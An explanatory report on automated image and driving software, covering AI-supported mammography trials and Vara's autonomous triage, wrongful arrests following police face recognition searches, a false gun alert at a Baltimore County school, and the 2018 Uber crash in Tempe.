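MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) was a trial in Sweden's public screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each exam as usual. In the other group, a program first scored each exam's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist then read the exams that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists saw the score, and the program also marked suspicious spots on exams that scored 8 or more.

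About 90% of the exams in the software group went to a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, a journal review. With two readers for the other 10%, every 100 exams require 90 + 2 × 10 = 110 readings, 45% fewer than the 200 required when two people read every exam. The trial measured a 44% reduction.

Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues published the final results in *The Lancet* in January 2026 as *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. The detection rates in the first row come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez reviews in *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026).

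| | With software | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Large interval cancers | 38 | 48 |
| Interval cancers of more aggressive types | 43 | 59 |

An interval cancer is a cancer that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. Some of these tumours grew after the exam, and others were already there but the readers missed them. Interval cancers are typically more aggressive than other breast cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. A new way of reading scans that missed more of them would therefore be dangerous even if it found more cancers overall.

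Interval cancers are the cancers that screening missed, so they can also be used to calculate sensitivity. With software, sensitivity was 6.4 / (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Any reader can raise sensitivity by calling back more women, but that normally lowers specificity. Here specificity stayed at 98.5%, so reading with software was better at telling cancer from healthy tissue. The d′ of the whole process rose from about 2.8 to 3.0.

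The main question was whether reading with software would lead to more interval cancers. Gommers and colleagues ran MASAI as a non-inferiority trial, which tests whether a new method is worse than the old one by more than a set margin, in this case 20%. The rate of interval cancers with software was 0.88 times the rate with two radiologists, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of ratios reasonably compatible with the data) of 0.65 to 1.18. The new method met the margin because 1.18 is below 1.20.

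The method narrowly passed the test. The data are consistent with anything from a 35% fall in interval cancers to an 18% rise, so they do not show that the software prevented any. Lund University reports 82 interval cancers with the software and 93 without it, and two counts of that size would typically differ by about 13 (the square root of 82 + 93) through chance alone. If both groups had had 88, the range would have extended to a rise of about 34%, and the method would have failed the test even though the two groups had identical results.

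### What MASAI leaves open

Screening with software found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, or about 0.6 at the favourable end of the confidence interval. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have come to light within two years without the software. Some would have been found at the next screening, so those women got an earlier diagnosis. Others may never have caused harm. Finding those is called overdiagnosis, and it leads to unnecessary treatment.

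Some evidence suggests that overdiagnosis explains only part of the increase. Most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* interprets as a sign of benefit. Sensitivity rose for invasive cancers but not for in-situ cancers, which have not spread into the surrounding tissue and in some cases never would. But a slow-growing invasive tumour can also remain harmless for the rest of a woman's life. Sánchez points out that none of the three published analyses of the trial measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

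The trial also changed two things at once, and its results do not separate their effects. The software decided how many radiologists would read an exam, and it showed those radiologists a score and marks. A single radiologist who saw a low score might have looked less carefully, or might have worked better with fewer exams to read.

In the MASAI trial, a radiologist read every exam and could overrule a low score from the software. The trial is good evidence that software can replace the second reader of most mammograms, but it doesn't show what would have happened if the software had reported the low-scoring ones without a radiologist.

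### Everyday use in Germany

The German PRAIM study, published in *Nature Medicine* in 2025, was more than four times as large as MASAI but less controlled. According to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*, the study covered 463,094 women and 119 radiologists at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each exam, as German rules require, and could choose whether to use software from Vara, a Berlin company. They used it for 260,739 of the women.

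| | With software | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 |
| Positive predictive value of a callback | 17.9% | 14.9% |
| Positive predictive value of a biopsy | 64.5% | 59.2% |

The software group did better on every measure, but because radiologists chose when to use the software, the two groups may have differed from the start. If radiologists used it slightly more often when an exam looked suspicious, the software group would contain more cancers even if the software did nothing. Statistical adjustment can reduce this bias but cannot rule it out. MASAI avoided the problem by assigning women at random.

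Another reason for caution is that the software's developer partly funded PRAIM and helped write it up, as Colbert, Druga and colleagues (2026) note in *Vertrauenswürdige KI im Gesundheitswesen*, a policy paper from a working group of the Global Health Hub Germany. The researchers registered the study eight months after it began, and nobody told the women that software was involved. Colbert and colleagues also discuss the widely quoted finding that radiologists spent 43% less time on exams that the software had labelled normal. The researchers measured reading times only in the software group, so the 43% is not a comparison with ordinary reading.

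Results from elsewhere make it less likely that PRAIM's findings are artefacts. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that in Denmark, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 per 1,000 when radiologists used AI, while false positives fell from 2.39% to 1.63%. That comparison was not randomised either, but the gain in detection is close to PRAIM's, and MASAI's was larger.

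### Software that reports alone

Vara's breast cancer screening software went from advising radiologists to replacing them in two steps. In October 2025, it received a European certificate to act as an independent second reader. On 2 September 2026, it received another for what the company calls autonomous triage. According to *Vara receives world-first CE certification for autonomous AI in breast cancer screening* (2026), a press release published by the investor VI Partners, the new certificate allows the software to report an exam that it classifies as clearly normal without any radiologist reading it. At least one radiologist must read every other exam. The certificate covers only organised screening, not women who have symptoms.

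Vara names PRAIM, the largest published study, as an important part of the evidence for the certificate. But as The Next Web points out, PRAIM tested software that supported two radiologists, which is not the use that the certificate allows. The study therefore does not show how the software would perform in a screening programme that used it as certified. An independent body, which Vara has not named, assessed the product before certification and may have seen other data.

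A CE certificate allows a company to sell a device in Europe, and national rules decide whether a screening programme can use it. Germany's rules leave no room for autonomous triage:

- The Bundesumweltministerium's *Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung* (2018), the environment ministry's regulation on breast screening, requires two qualified people to read each exam independently.
- The G-BA's *Richtlinie des Gemeinsamen Bundesausschusses über die Früherkennung von Krebserkrankungen* (2026), a directive from the committee that decides what public health insurance covers, specifies that both must be doctors and that neither may know the other's finding.

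A draft amendment to the regulation, the Bundesumweltministerium's *Zweite Verordnung zur Änderung der Brustkrebs-Früherkennungs-Verordnung*, would lower the starting age from 50 to 45 and relax the supervision of staff who take the images, but it would not change the two-reader rule. Vara says its software already runs in more than half of Germany's screening programme, so the users who cannot use the new mode are probably its largest group.

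Other countries may have looser rules. The press release says the new mode is available to programmes across Europe but names none that uses it, and Vara says programmes will not adopt it "tomorrow". Germany has gone a little further outside its screening programme. In Schleswig-Holstein, the QuaMaDi programme examines women whom doctors have referred for a mammogram. Two radiologists used to read each mammogram, but since July 2025 software has been allowed to do the second reading, according to the health insurer AOK (2025).

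### Chest X-rays and eyes

Regulators let software report alone on some chest X-rays before they allowed it in breast imaging. ChestLink, a program from the Lithuanian startup Oxipit, is certified in Europe to report normal chest X-rays. *AI Enters the Radiology Department* explains that it checks each X-ray for 75 kinds of abnormality, writes a report if it finds none, and otherwise passes the image to a radiologist.

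A chest X-ray is harder to declare normal than a screening mammogram, where the readers are looking for only one disease. Suppose each of the 75 checks wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000, independently of the others. About 93% of healthy people ($0.999^{75}$) would then pass every check, and the other 7% would still need a radiologist. Allowing fewer false alarms would save radiologists more time but miss more disease. A disease that none of the checks covers might also pass as normal.

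In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first autonomous diagnostic program, IDx-DR. The program looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes, in photographs taken at a general practice, and no clinician interprets the result. Sánchez reports a trial of this kind of screening in 900 people with diabetes, in which the software had a sensitivity of 87.2% and a specificity of 90.7%, meeting the targets agreed with the FDA. In a general practice, the software probably adds an examination that many patients would not otherwise have had that day. In breast screening, it would replace a person who already reads the women's scans, so the two uses need different evidence.

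The FDA has cleared mammogram programs for jobs other than reporting scans without a radiologist. In November 2026 it cleared a DeepHealth program that estimates a woman's five-year risk of breast cancer from a 3D mammogram (Imaging Technology News, *FDA Clears DeepHealth's AI that Can Predict Five-Year Breast Cancer Risk*, 2026). AuntMinnie's *DeepHealth gets FDA nod for two mammography AI tools* describes two more, one that finds calcium deposits in the arteries of the breast and one that takes a woman's earlier exams into account. Vara describes its certificate as the first anywhere for reporting screening mammograms without a radiologist. If that is right, no program had FDA clearance to do so when Vara made its announcement.

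### When good results do not carry over

Software that reads mammograms well in one study can do much worse on other women. APA-Science's *Künstliche Intelligenz bei Brustkrebs-Früherkennung zu ungenau* describes a review of earlier mammography programs. Five small studies had reported good results, but larger studies did not reproduce them. In three large studies with 79,910 women, most of the programs were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all were less accurate than two or more radiologists together. These programs are older than the ones in MASAI and PRAIM, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate current software is, but they show how much small studies can mislead a hospital that relies on them.

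How software compares with radiologists depends partly on how researchers test the radiologists. In reader studies, where radiologists work through a prepared set of exams, the software often beats them. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, gives a pooled AUC of 0.87 for software and 0.81 for people on ordinary mammograms. When researchers instead compared software with the readings radiologists had made during actual screening, the two performed about equally well.

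A failure can also go unnoticed after a hospital has started using a program. Sánchez describes one that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from patients' records. When researchers tested it independently, its AUC was 0.63, not far above the 0.5 expected from chance, and its calibration had worsened without anyone noticing in routine use. The program did not read images, but image software faces the same risk whenever a hospital buys a new scanner or a screening programme starts to invite younger women. Staff would find the weakness hard to see because a bad prediction looks no different from a good one.

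Vara's monitoring system, ATMON, tracks changes in mammography hardware, daily performance signals, and the rates of detected cancers and callbacks at each site. If the signals or rates move outside set limits, the site returns to full reading by radiologists. A sudden shift in healthy women's scores caused by a new scanner would show up quickly, but a slow decline in cancer detection is much harder to spot. Suppose a site screens 3,000 women a month and normally finds 6.4 cancers per 1,000, or about 19 a month. If the software began to miss one in ten of them, it would take about 21 months, or 400 expected cancers, before the shortfall, 40 cancers, was twice the usual random variation of 20.

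### The case for and against removing the last reader

The main argument for letting software report mammograms alone is that radiologists spend most of their screening time on healthy women. Vara, which has a commercial interest in the change, says around 97% of mammograms are normal and argues that programmes can't keep reading them all twice with a shrinking workforce. Germany's environment ministry expects the lower starting age for screening to add about 600,000 exams a year to the present 3.5 million. However, the ministry describes a shortage of staff to take the X-rays, which reading software would not ease.

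A simple model shows why clearing some exams automatically could be fairly safe. In the model, 600 of 100,000 women have cancer, and a hypothetical program scores their exams and reports the lowest-scoring ones as normal. The scores follow two bell curves, one for women with cancer and one for women without, and the program has a d′ of 3, meaning the curves' averages are three standard deviations apart.

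| Share of exams reported as normal | Cancers among them |
|---|---|
| 50% | 1 |
| 70% | 4 |
| 90% | 27 |
| 97% | 89 |

If the software cleared half of the exams, it would miss almost no cancers, and two radiologists would also have missed some of those. In MASAI's control group, 176 women per 100,000 had an interval cancer, meaning one diagnosed between screenings. The risk rises steeply as the software clears more exams, so the choice of threshold matters more than the decision to automate. The table probably underestimates missed cancers in its first few rows, because a bell curve allows for very few cancers that the software would rate as completely normal. In the Dutch study of mammograms, the program classified a breast with an early cancer as definitely normal.

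Many doctors accept a smaller step, in which software replaces one of the two readers. According to a German clinical guideline quoted by DocCheck, a medical news site, software has the potential to reduce the work of double reading with results at least as good. In *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms*, a simulation on past exams, replacing one reader roughly halved the number of readings. The results also depend on which reader the software replaces. The second readers in this study had more experience and performed better than the first, so the researchers expected to find fewer cancers when software replaced the second reader. In earlier simulations, sensitivity was lower, equal or higher depending on the threshold and the women studied.

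Colbert and colleagues argue that the software's safeguards are too weak, though they do not reject the software itself. Outside studies, Vara evaluates its own model, and no independent body can trace what the software did. Beyond age and breast density, there is little public evidence of how it performs in different groups of women, and none on ethnicity or income. They want independent validation, continued public oversight after introduction, and clear information for patients. These objections carry more weight when no radiologist reads the exam, because a cancer the software misses then has no other chance of being found until symptoms appear or the next screening.

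European law will require human oversight of such systems, though The Next Web reports that the requirement applies to medical devices only from August 2028. Vara presents ATMON as a way to provide this oversight. It is debatable whether a person who supervises a monitoring system is overseeing the reading of any particular scan. ATMON can withdraw the software from a site, but it does not show anyone the mammogram that the software misread.

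A randomised trial could settle much of the disagreement by comparing interval cancer rates under autonomous triage and ordinary double reading. The trial would have to be larger than MASAI. If the two methods produced identical rates, researchers would need about 260,000 women to rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers, and about 960,000 to rule out a 10% increase. Germany screens 960,000 women in less than four months, but it would first have to change its two-reader rule or exempt the trial.

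## What happens when software identifies suspects and weapons for the police?

Police use image software to identify unknown faces, find wanted people in crowds, and look for guns on security cameras. These systems have led to many arrests of wanted people. In the United States, they have also contributed to at least 15 known wrongful arrests. In the two cases described here, investigators could easily have obtained evidence that would have cleared the suspect.

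### How a face search works

A search begins with a probe image, a picture of the unknown person. The program finds the face, may resize or enhance it, and converts it into a template, according to the *First Amended Complaint* (2026), which the American Civil Liberties Union filed in court on behalf of Robert Dillon, a Florida man. A template is a list of numbers, typically several hundred, that a neural network computes from the face. The network is trained to give similar templates to photographs of the same person and dissimilar templates to photographs of different people.

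The program then compares the probe's template with the template of every stored photograph. A common measure of similarity between templates $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$s = \frac{a \cdot b}{|a|\,|b|}$$

A score of 1 means that the two templates point in the same direction. Suppose that templates had only two numbers and the probe's was (0.60, 0.80). A gallery of four photographs might give these scores:

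| Stored photograph | Template | Score |
|---|---|---|
| The culprit | (0.50, 0.87) | 0.99 |
| Stranger A | (0.80, 0.60) | 0.96 |
| Stranger B | (0, 1) | 0.80 |
| Stranger C | (1, 0) | 0.60 |

The program sorts the faces by score and reports the top of the list, which may be a few faces or hundreds. Some face always comes first, even if the culprit's photograph is not in the gallery. In that case it is stranger A, still with a score of 0.96, and nobody can tell from that score that the culprit is missing. In a gallery of millions, the top stranger will probably look a lot like the culprit.

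An agency can set a threshold so that a search returns nobody if every score falls below it, but agencies that want leads have a reason to set it low or not use one. Some programs report the score as a percentage and others on a scale up to 1,000, but it is not the probability that the match is correct. A score of 93% can belong to the right person or to the most similar stranger.

### Accuracy on good and bad photographs

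NIST measures how often programs fail to find a person who is in the gallery. In 2018 it reported that the best program failed in 0.2% of searches of 26.6 million photographs, compared with 4% for the best program in 2014. By 2025 the Japanese company NEC reported an error rate of 0.07% on NIST's test with a gallery of 12 million people.

Those results come from police portraits, in which people face the camera in good light. William Crumpler of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, noted in 2020 that one leading program's error rate in NIST's tests rose from 0.1% on such portraits to 9.3% on pictures of people going about their business. Programs have improved since, as Grother's searches with sunglasses and turned heads showed. But the rate of missed people covers only searches for someone who is in the gallery, so a low rate does not rule out false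 matches like the one from Grother's blurred image.

False matches are also more common for some groups than for others, and NIST's 2019 study of demographic effects found that the rate often differed by a factor of 10 to 100. It also found that in searches of US police photographs, many programs made the most false matches for Black women. Some programs developed in China did not have higher false match rates for East Asian faces, which suggests that the mix of faces in the training data matters.

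In December 2025 the British government published a test of the program that police forces used to search the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, searched for people who were not in the gallery and counted how often the program nevertheless returned a candidate. At a low threshold, the results were:

| People searched for | Searches with a false match |
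|---|---|
| White | 0.04% |
| Asian | 4.0% |
| Black | 5.5% |
| Black men | 0.4% |
| Black women | 9.9% |

A Black woman was about 250 times as likely as a white person to trigger a false match. According to *The Guardian*, police chiefs learned of the problem in 2024 and raised the match threshold. This greatly reduced the difference, but it also cut the share of searches that produced a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were losing leads, and the chiefs reversed the change a month later. The percentages do not show how many of the lost leads would have been correct. The Home Office said it had bought a newer program that showed no significant bias in testing.

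### Angela Lipps

In April and May 2025, a woman used a fake US Army identity card to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from banks around Fargo, North Dakota. Police in neighbouring West Fargo were investigating a similar case, and one of their investigators ran the photograph on the fake card through face recognition software. The software returned a social media photo of Angela Lipps, a 50-year-old grandmother in Tennessee, as a potential lead, according to ABC News' *Grandmother falsely accused of bank theft after alleged AI facial recognition match* (2026), which describes the lawsuit Lipps later filed.

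West Fargo police passed the result to Fargo police. Fargo's detectives wrongly assumed that West Fargo had also searched the surveillance photos of the suspect, Fargo's police chief, Dave Zibolski, said in MPR News' *Fargo police chief apologizes for mistakes in AI-aided arrest* (2026). The search had compared Lipps only with the face on the card, and a fraudster can put anyone's face on a card. The software may have matched the picture correctly, if the forger had copied it from Lipps's social media page.

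Reason's *Fargo Police Refuse To Apologize To Tennessee Grandma* (2026) reports that the detective on the case compared the surveillance video with Lipps's social media and driver's licence photo. Lipps says in her lawsuit that her build, facial features and tattoos differed from those of the woman in the video. She also alleges that the detective knew she lived in Tennessee and had no unexplained money, according to TechSpot's *Grandmother jailed for six months after facial recognition mistake* (2026). She alleges that the detective did not disclose that the match came from the fake card.

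*Woman files $10 million lawsuit against City of Fargo and Police detective* (Coen, 2026) gives the police department's timeline. Fargo police sent the case to the state's attorney on 2 June, and on 1 July the prosecutors brought charges and a judge issued a warrant. US Marshals arrested Lipps at gunpoint on 14 July while she was babysitting. She spent 108 days in a Tennessee jail, partly because a court there first had to deal with alleged probation violations in an unrelated case. She reached the jail in Fargo on 30 October. She could not pay the $100,000 bond.

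According to that timeline, police first interviewed her on 19 December, more than five months after her arrest. Her lawyer had bank records that placed her in Tennessee, about 1,200 miles away, at the time of the thefts. She left jail on Christmas Eve after 163 days in custody, having lost her home, her car and her dog. Bank records are routine evidence in a fraud case, and the police could have sought them before asking for a warrant. No one had run the surveillance photos through face recognition either. Zibolski did not send them to a state database until March 2026.

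Zibolski said that his department first learned on 5 December that Lipps was in custody. But Kramer reports in *Attorney discusses potential lawsuit after Tennessee grandmother jailed by facial recognition error* that six Fargo detectives received an email about her arrest in July.

At first Zibolski defended the investigation by saying that a prosecutor and a judge had both found probable cause, the level of evidence an arrest requires. But they could judge only what the detective gave them. On 24 March Zibolski acknowledged errors and apologised for the damage to public trust. He did not apologise to Lipps, because the investigation was still open. The department's interim chief later told A&E Crime + Investigation that the initial investigation "could have been more complete." Lipps is seeking $10 million. The city denies all her allegations and has asked a federal judge to dismiss the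 case for good, according to Electric 94.9's *Fargo Police ask judge to dismiss Elizabethton resident’s $10 million suit* (2026).

### Robert Dillon

Lipps's case went wrong because the police searched the wrong picture. In Dillon's case the picture showed the suspect, but the ACLU alleges that its quality was too poor for a search. This account comes from the ACLU's complaint, so it gives only one side.

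Shortly before midnight on 2 November 2023, a man in a McDonald's in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, repeatedly asked a girl under 12 to leave with him. The next morning a police officer used a phone to photograph the surveillance video on a computer screen. The suspect's face was small, partly in shadow and turned away from the camera. The ACLU believes that the police later searched with these photos instead of exporting a clean copy.

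The restaurant's manager told the lead investigator, Scott O'Connell, that the man was a regular customer. O'Connell sent the pictures to other agencies, and James Walters, a sergeant at the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office, submitted them to a face recognition program. Dillon was among the candidates it returned. On 15 December Walters emailed O'Connell, who wrote in his notes that the photos "revealed a 93% match on facial features" to Dillon, a commercial crabber who lived more than 300 miles away in Fort Myers. The ACLU says that Walters did not pass on the number of other candidates, their scores, or any warning about the picture's quality, and that O'Connell apparently did not ask.

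O'Connell phoned Dillon the same day and said he was looking at Dillon's mugshot and the video and was convinced they showed the same man. Dillon answered that he had never been to Jacksonville Beach and had a scar running from his hairline to his nose. According to the complaint, O'Connell did not check the video for the scar or record the call in the case file.

In January another officer showed the manager photographs of Dillon and five other people, and she wrote that she was "100% percent sure" of Dillon's. She had been busy on the night of the encounter, more than two months earlier, and had missed much of it. Nobody showed the photographs to the girl.

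The ACLU argues that a line-up of this kind cannot confirm a face match. The software picks someone who resembles the culprit, and the police then choose the other photographs to resemble that person, so the software's candidate is likely to be the closest match to the witness's memory even if innocent. As a hypothetical example, suppose a witness would pick the real culprit 80% of the time, an innocent suspect found in some other way 10% of the time, and an innocent lookalike found by the software 50% of the time. If the suspect had a 10% chance of being guilty before the line-up, being picked raises that chance to 47% for a suspect found in some other way, but to only 15% for one found by the software.

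O'Connell did ask for a search of licence plate cameras, which found neither of Dillon's vehicles in the county on the day of the incident or the days on either side. This is weak evidence alone, since Dillon could have travelled another way. The restaurant may have had stronger evidence. The suspect had apparently ordered online or through the McDonald's app, which links an order to a payment method, phone number or email address, and older video might have shown the regular customer's earlier visits more clearly. The ACLU believes the police asked for neither the order records nor the older video. The police also did not seek location records for Dillon's phone.

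The case file has no entries between 19 January and 31 July 2024, when O'Connell applied for a warrant. His application cited the 93% match and the manager's choice. It left out the licence plate result, Dillon's denial, the distance to his home and the manager's remark about a regular customer. A judge signed the warrant the next day. A deputy arrested Dillon at home in front of his wife on 26 August, and Dillon spent a night in jail. Prosecutors dropped the charges on 24 October.

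Each agency has placed the responsibility elsewhere. The Jacksonville Beach police said that the decision to issue a warrant belonged solely to the state attorney's office. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, whose office ran the search, said he would probably throw out an officer who offered a face match as probable cause. The Pinellas County Sheriff's Office runs FACES, a Florida face database that held more than 38.5 million images in 2022. In ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026), the office insisted that results are "never 'matches'" and said that liability rested solely with the officer who treated one as probable cause. The ACLU also sued Pinellas in June 2026 but left it out of the amended complaint in July.

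### How many cases there are

In July 2026 the ACLU counted 15 known wrongful arrests in the United States that followed incorrect face recognition results. In more than half of them, a witness had picked the wrong person from a set of photographs. The complaint's list of cases does not include Jason Killinger, whom police in Reno, Nevada, arrested after a casino's system matched his face. The ACLU and the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, have since joined his lawsuit (Burt, 2026, *Civil liberties groups join lawsuit over Reno PD reliance on third-party LFR*).

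The true number of wrongful arrests is probably higher, because these cases can take years to come to light. Maryland police had Kimberlee Williams of Oklahoma arrested in June 2021, but the public did not learn of it until April 2026. Suspects who never find out that the police used face recognition cannot report the mistake. The count also doesn't show how often searches lead to wrongful arrests, because that would require knowing the number of searches.

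### Rules against arresting on a match alone

Since April 2022, Jacksonville Beach police officers had been under orders to treat results from the face recognition system FACES strictly as leads and to act on the agency's "own identity determination". The order did not explain how to make that determination, so an officer could consider a photo line-up enough.

Fargo adopted a stricter policy the day after Zibolski's apology. Under the Fargo Police Department's *Facial Recognition Technology Use* (2026), officers may not arrest anyone solely on a face recognition result or use one as the only identification for probable cause. They have to record how many leads a search produced and review the case with a supervisor for independent evidence before it goes to a prosecutor. They may no longer use other police departments' software. They should also submit every available image of the suspect,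 which might have prevented the mistake over the fake card.

The policy has a gap, though, because its examples of further checks include reviewing open social media accounts, alongside interviews, phone data and bank records. The detective in Lipps's case had already looked at her social media photos. Comparing more pictures of the candidate with the suspect mostly repeats the software's comparison, whereas bank or phone records can show that the match is wrong.

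Detroit and Indiana prohibit arrests based only on a face match followed by a photo line-up. The ACLU counts at least 20 US jurisdictions that have banned police use of face recognition, including San Francisco, Boston and Vermont.

### The bag of crisps in Baltimore County

Weapon detection software searches camera images for objects that look like guns. On the evening of 20 October 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old pupil, was sitting outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland, after football practice. He had been eating Doritos. The school's system, made by Omnilert, flagged an image of him as showing a possible gun.

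Omnilert said its own reviewers looked at the image and passed it to the school system's safety team. The safety team found no weapon and cancelled the alert. But the principal, not realising it had been cancelled, reported it to the school's police officer, who called the local precinct. Officers arrived with guns drawn, made Allen kneel, handcuffed and searched him, and found only the crisp packet.

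Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said the process had worked as intended. The schools superintendent said the program had done its job, which was to prompt a person to look. That is a fair description of the software's role, since guns are rare at schools and many alerts will be false. But Omnilert's reviewers had looked at the image and still sent it on, and the cancellation did not reach the person who was about to call the police. The officers then had to treat the report as real.

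### Live cameras in London and Western Australia

Unlike the searches that led to Lipps and Dillon, live face recognition compares passers-by with a watch list of people the police are looking for, using cameras on a parked van or mounted in a busy place. The list is usually far smaller than a database of millions of photographs, so there are fewer chance matches. The software alerts officers only when a score passes the threshold, and they can then stop the person and check their identity on the spot.

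London's Metropolitan Police reported 962 arrests from live facial recognition in the year to September 2025. The cameras scanned more than 3 million faces and produced about 2,000 alerts. Ten of the alerts were false, and none of those led to an arrest. In earlier trials in London, in 2018 and 2019, University of Essex researchers found that the system had wrongly matched 14 of the 22 people whom officers stopped.

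Western Australia's police ran a facial recognition trial from 22 June to 31 October 2026 at 43 locations in and around Perth and in the regions. They scanned about 1.38 million faces, arrested 122 people and had nine false alerts, according to CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Technology and False Arrest* (2026), a summary of press reports by a company that sells face comparison software. Officers spoke to the nine people wrongly flagged and arrested none. The police calculated an error rate of 0.00065% by dividing the nine false alerts by all the faces scanned. Almost none of the people scanned were on the watch list, so the share of alerts that were correct is more informative. If each arrest followed a correct alert, that share was at least 122 out of 131, or 93%.

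Eight of the ten false alerts in London involved Black people. The Metropolitan Police said the sample was too small to support conclusions. But if 30% of the people scanned had been Black and everyone had faced the same risk, eight or more of the ten alerts would have involved Black people by chance about once in 600 times. The makeup of the watch list may be part of the explanation, because false matches mostly pair people who look alike. A watch list with many Black people on it would produce more false alerts for Black passers-by, even if the software made errors equally often in every group.

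The arrest totals are a weaker measure of benefit than they seem. London made one arrest for about every 3,300 faces scanned and Western Australia one for every 11,300, but the difference may come from the length of the watch lists or the choice of streets. Some of the people arrested would have been caught anyway, at a traffic stop or at home. To find out how many, a force could draw up a list of wanted people, put a random half on the cameras' watch list, and a few months later compare how many people from each half it had arrested.

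## What happens when software watches the road in place of a driver?

Driverless taxis in several American cities now crash much less often per mile than human drivers. The best evidence comes from Waymo, Alphabet's driverless car company. But Waymo's cars have also repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, and US regulators are investigating whether Tesla's camera-based system warns drivers in time when glare or dust stops it from working. Driving software also has less time to act than software that reads mammograms or searches police photographs. A car at 45 mph covers 20 metres a second, so nobody can check most of the software's judgments before the car acts on them.

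### What a driver infers from a glance

When a ball rolls out from between parked cars, an experienced driver slows down before any child appears. The driver also slows for a stopped bus, because passengers may be about to cross in front of it. Knowledge of how streets work lets the driver respond to what is not yet visible. In Wischnewski and Peelen's experiments, people similarly used a scene to identify an object they could not recognise in isolation.

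An automated car makes decisions in stages, starting with its sensors. Cameras capture the colour of traffic lights and the writing on signs. Lidar sends out laser pulses and times their reflections. Light travels about 300,000 km a second, so a pulse that returns after 0.4 millionths of a second has gone 120 metres there and back, and the object is 60 metres away. Radar does the same with radio waves and can also measure an object's speed.

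Detection software then finds objects in these measurements and classifies each one, for example as a vehicle or a pedestrian. Tracking software links the detections over time to work out each object's direction and speed. The system uses these to predict where each object will go and plans a path that avoids them all.

When a ball rolls across the street, every stage of the software can work correctly and the car may still not slow down. The software detects a small object, tracks it and correctly predicts that it will be gone before the car arrives. This gives no reason to slow down unless the prediction stage also connects balls with children. That connection could be a rule a developer wrote or a pattern the software learned from recordings of real traffic.

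### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber hit and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the crash largely from the car's own recordings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

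The car was a modified Volvo with eight radars, eleven cameras and a lidar on its roof. It was driving itself along a route that Uber had mapped in advance, while an employee sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The road was dry and lit by street lights. The woman was crossing from the left at a point with no crosswalk. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was more than 100 metres away.

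| Seconds before impact | Software's label for her | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stays still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stays still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between staying still and following the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stays still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
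| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stays still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Into the car's path |

Uber's software kept reverting to the prediction that an object would stay still because it discarded the object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. Suppose the software locates a person 6 metres to the left of the car's path, and half a second later at 5.4 metres. She is moving at 1.2 metres a second and will reach the path in 4.5 seconds. If the software discards the first position, it can't calculate her speed, and it predicts that she will stay 5.4 metres from the path.

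The resets were only part of the problem. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough for the software to predict her movement, but it predicted that she would follow the traffic lane, as it did for vehicles and bicycles. It could predict that someone would cross mid-block only if it consistently classified them as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, which the NTSB attributes to her crossing away from a crosswalk.

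A correct prediction 2.5 seconds before impact could have given the car time to stop. The car was still about 47 metres from the woman, and it needed about 42 metres to stop under the software's limits on how hard it could brake and how quickly the braking could build up.

The software planned to steer around the pedestrian 1.5 seconds before impact, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. Avoiding her now required harder braking than the system's limits allowed. Uber had programmed the car to delay braking for one second in such an emergency so that the software could check the hazard and the operator could take over. No alarm alerted the operator when the delay began. Uber said it added the delay because it feared that false detections could make the car brake or swerve violently for no reason.

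After that second, the car still could not avoid her within its limits, and it was designed not to brake hard just to soften a collision. An alarm sounded 0.2 seconds before impact, and the car hit her at 39 mph. If it had braked as hard as the road allowed from 1.2 seconds before impact, it would have stopped in about 21 metres, which was roughly the distance left. Brakes need a moment to take hold, so the car might still have hit her, but much more slowly.

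Phone records show that the operator was streaming a television show, but she told investigators that she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's status. She spent 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. She looked down about 6 seconds before the crash, looked up about 1 second before it, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it. The pedestrian appears on the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but investigators who visited at the same time of night could see much further than the video suggests. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

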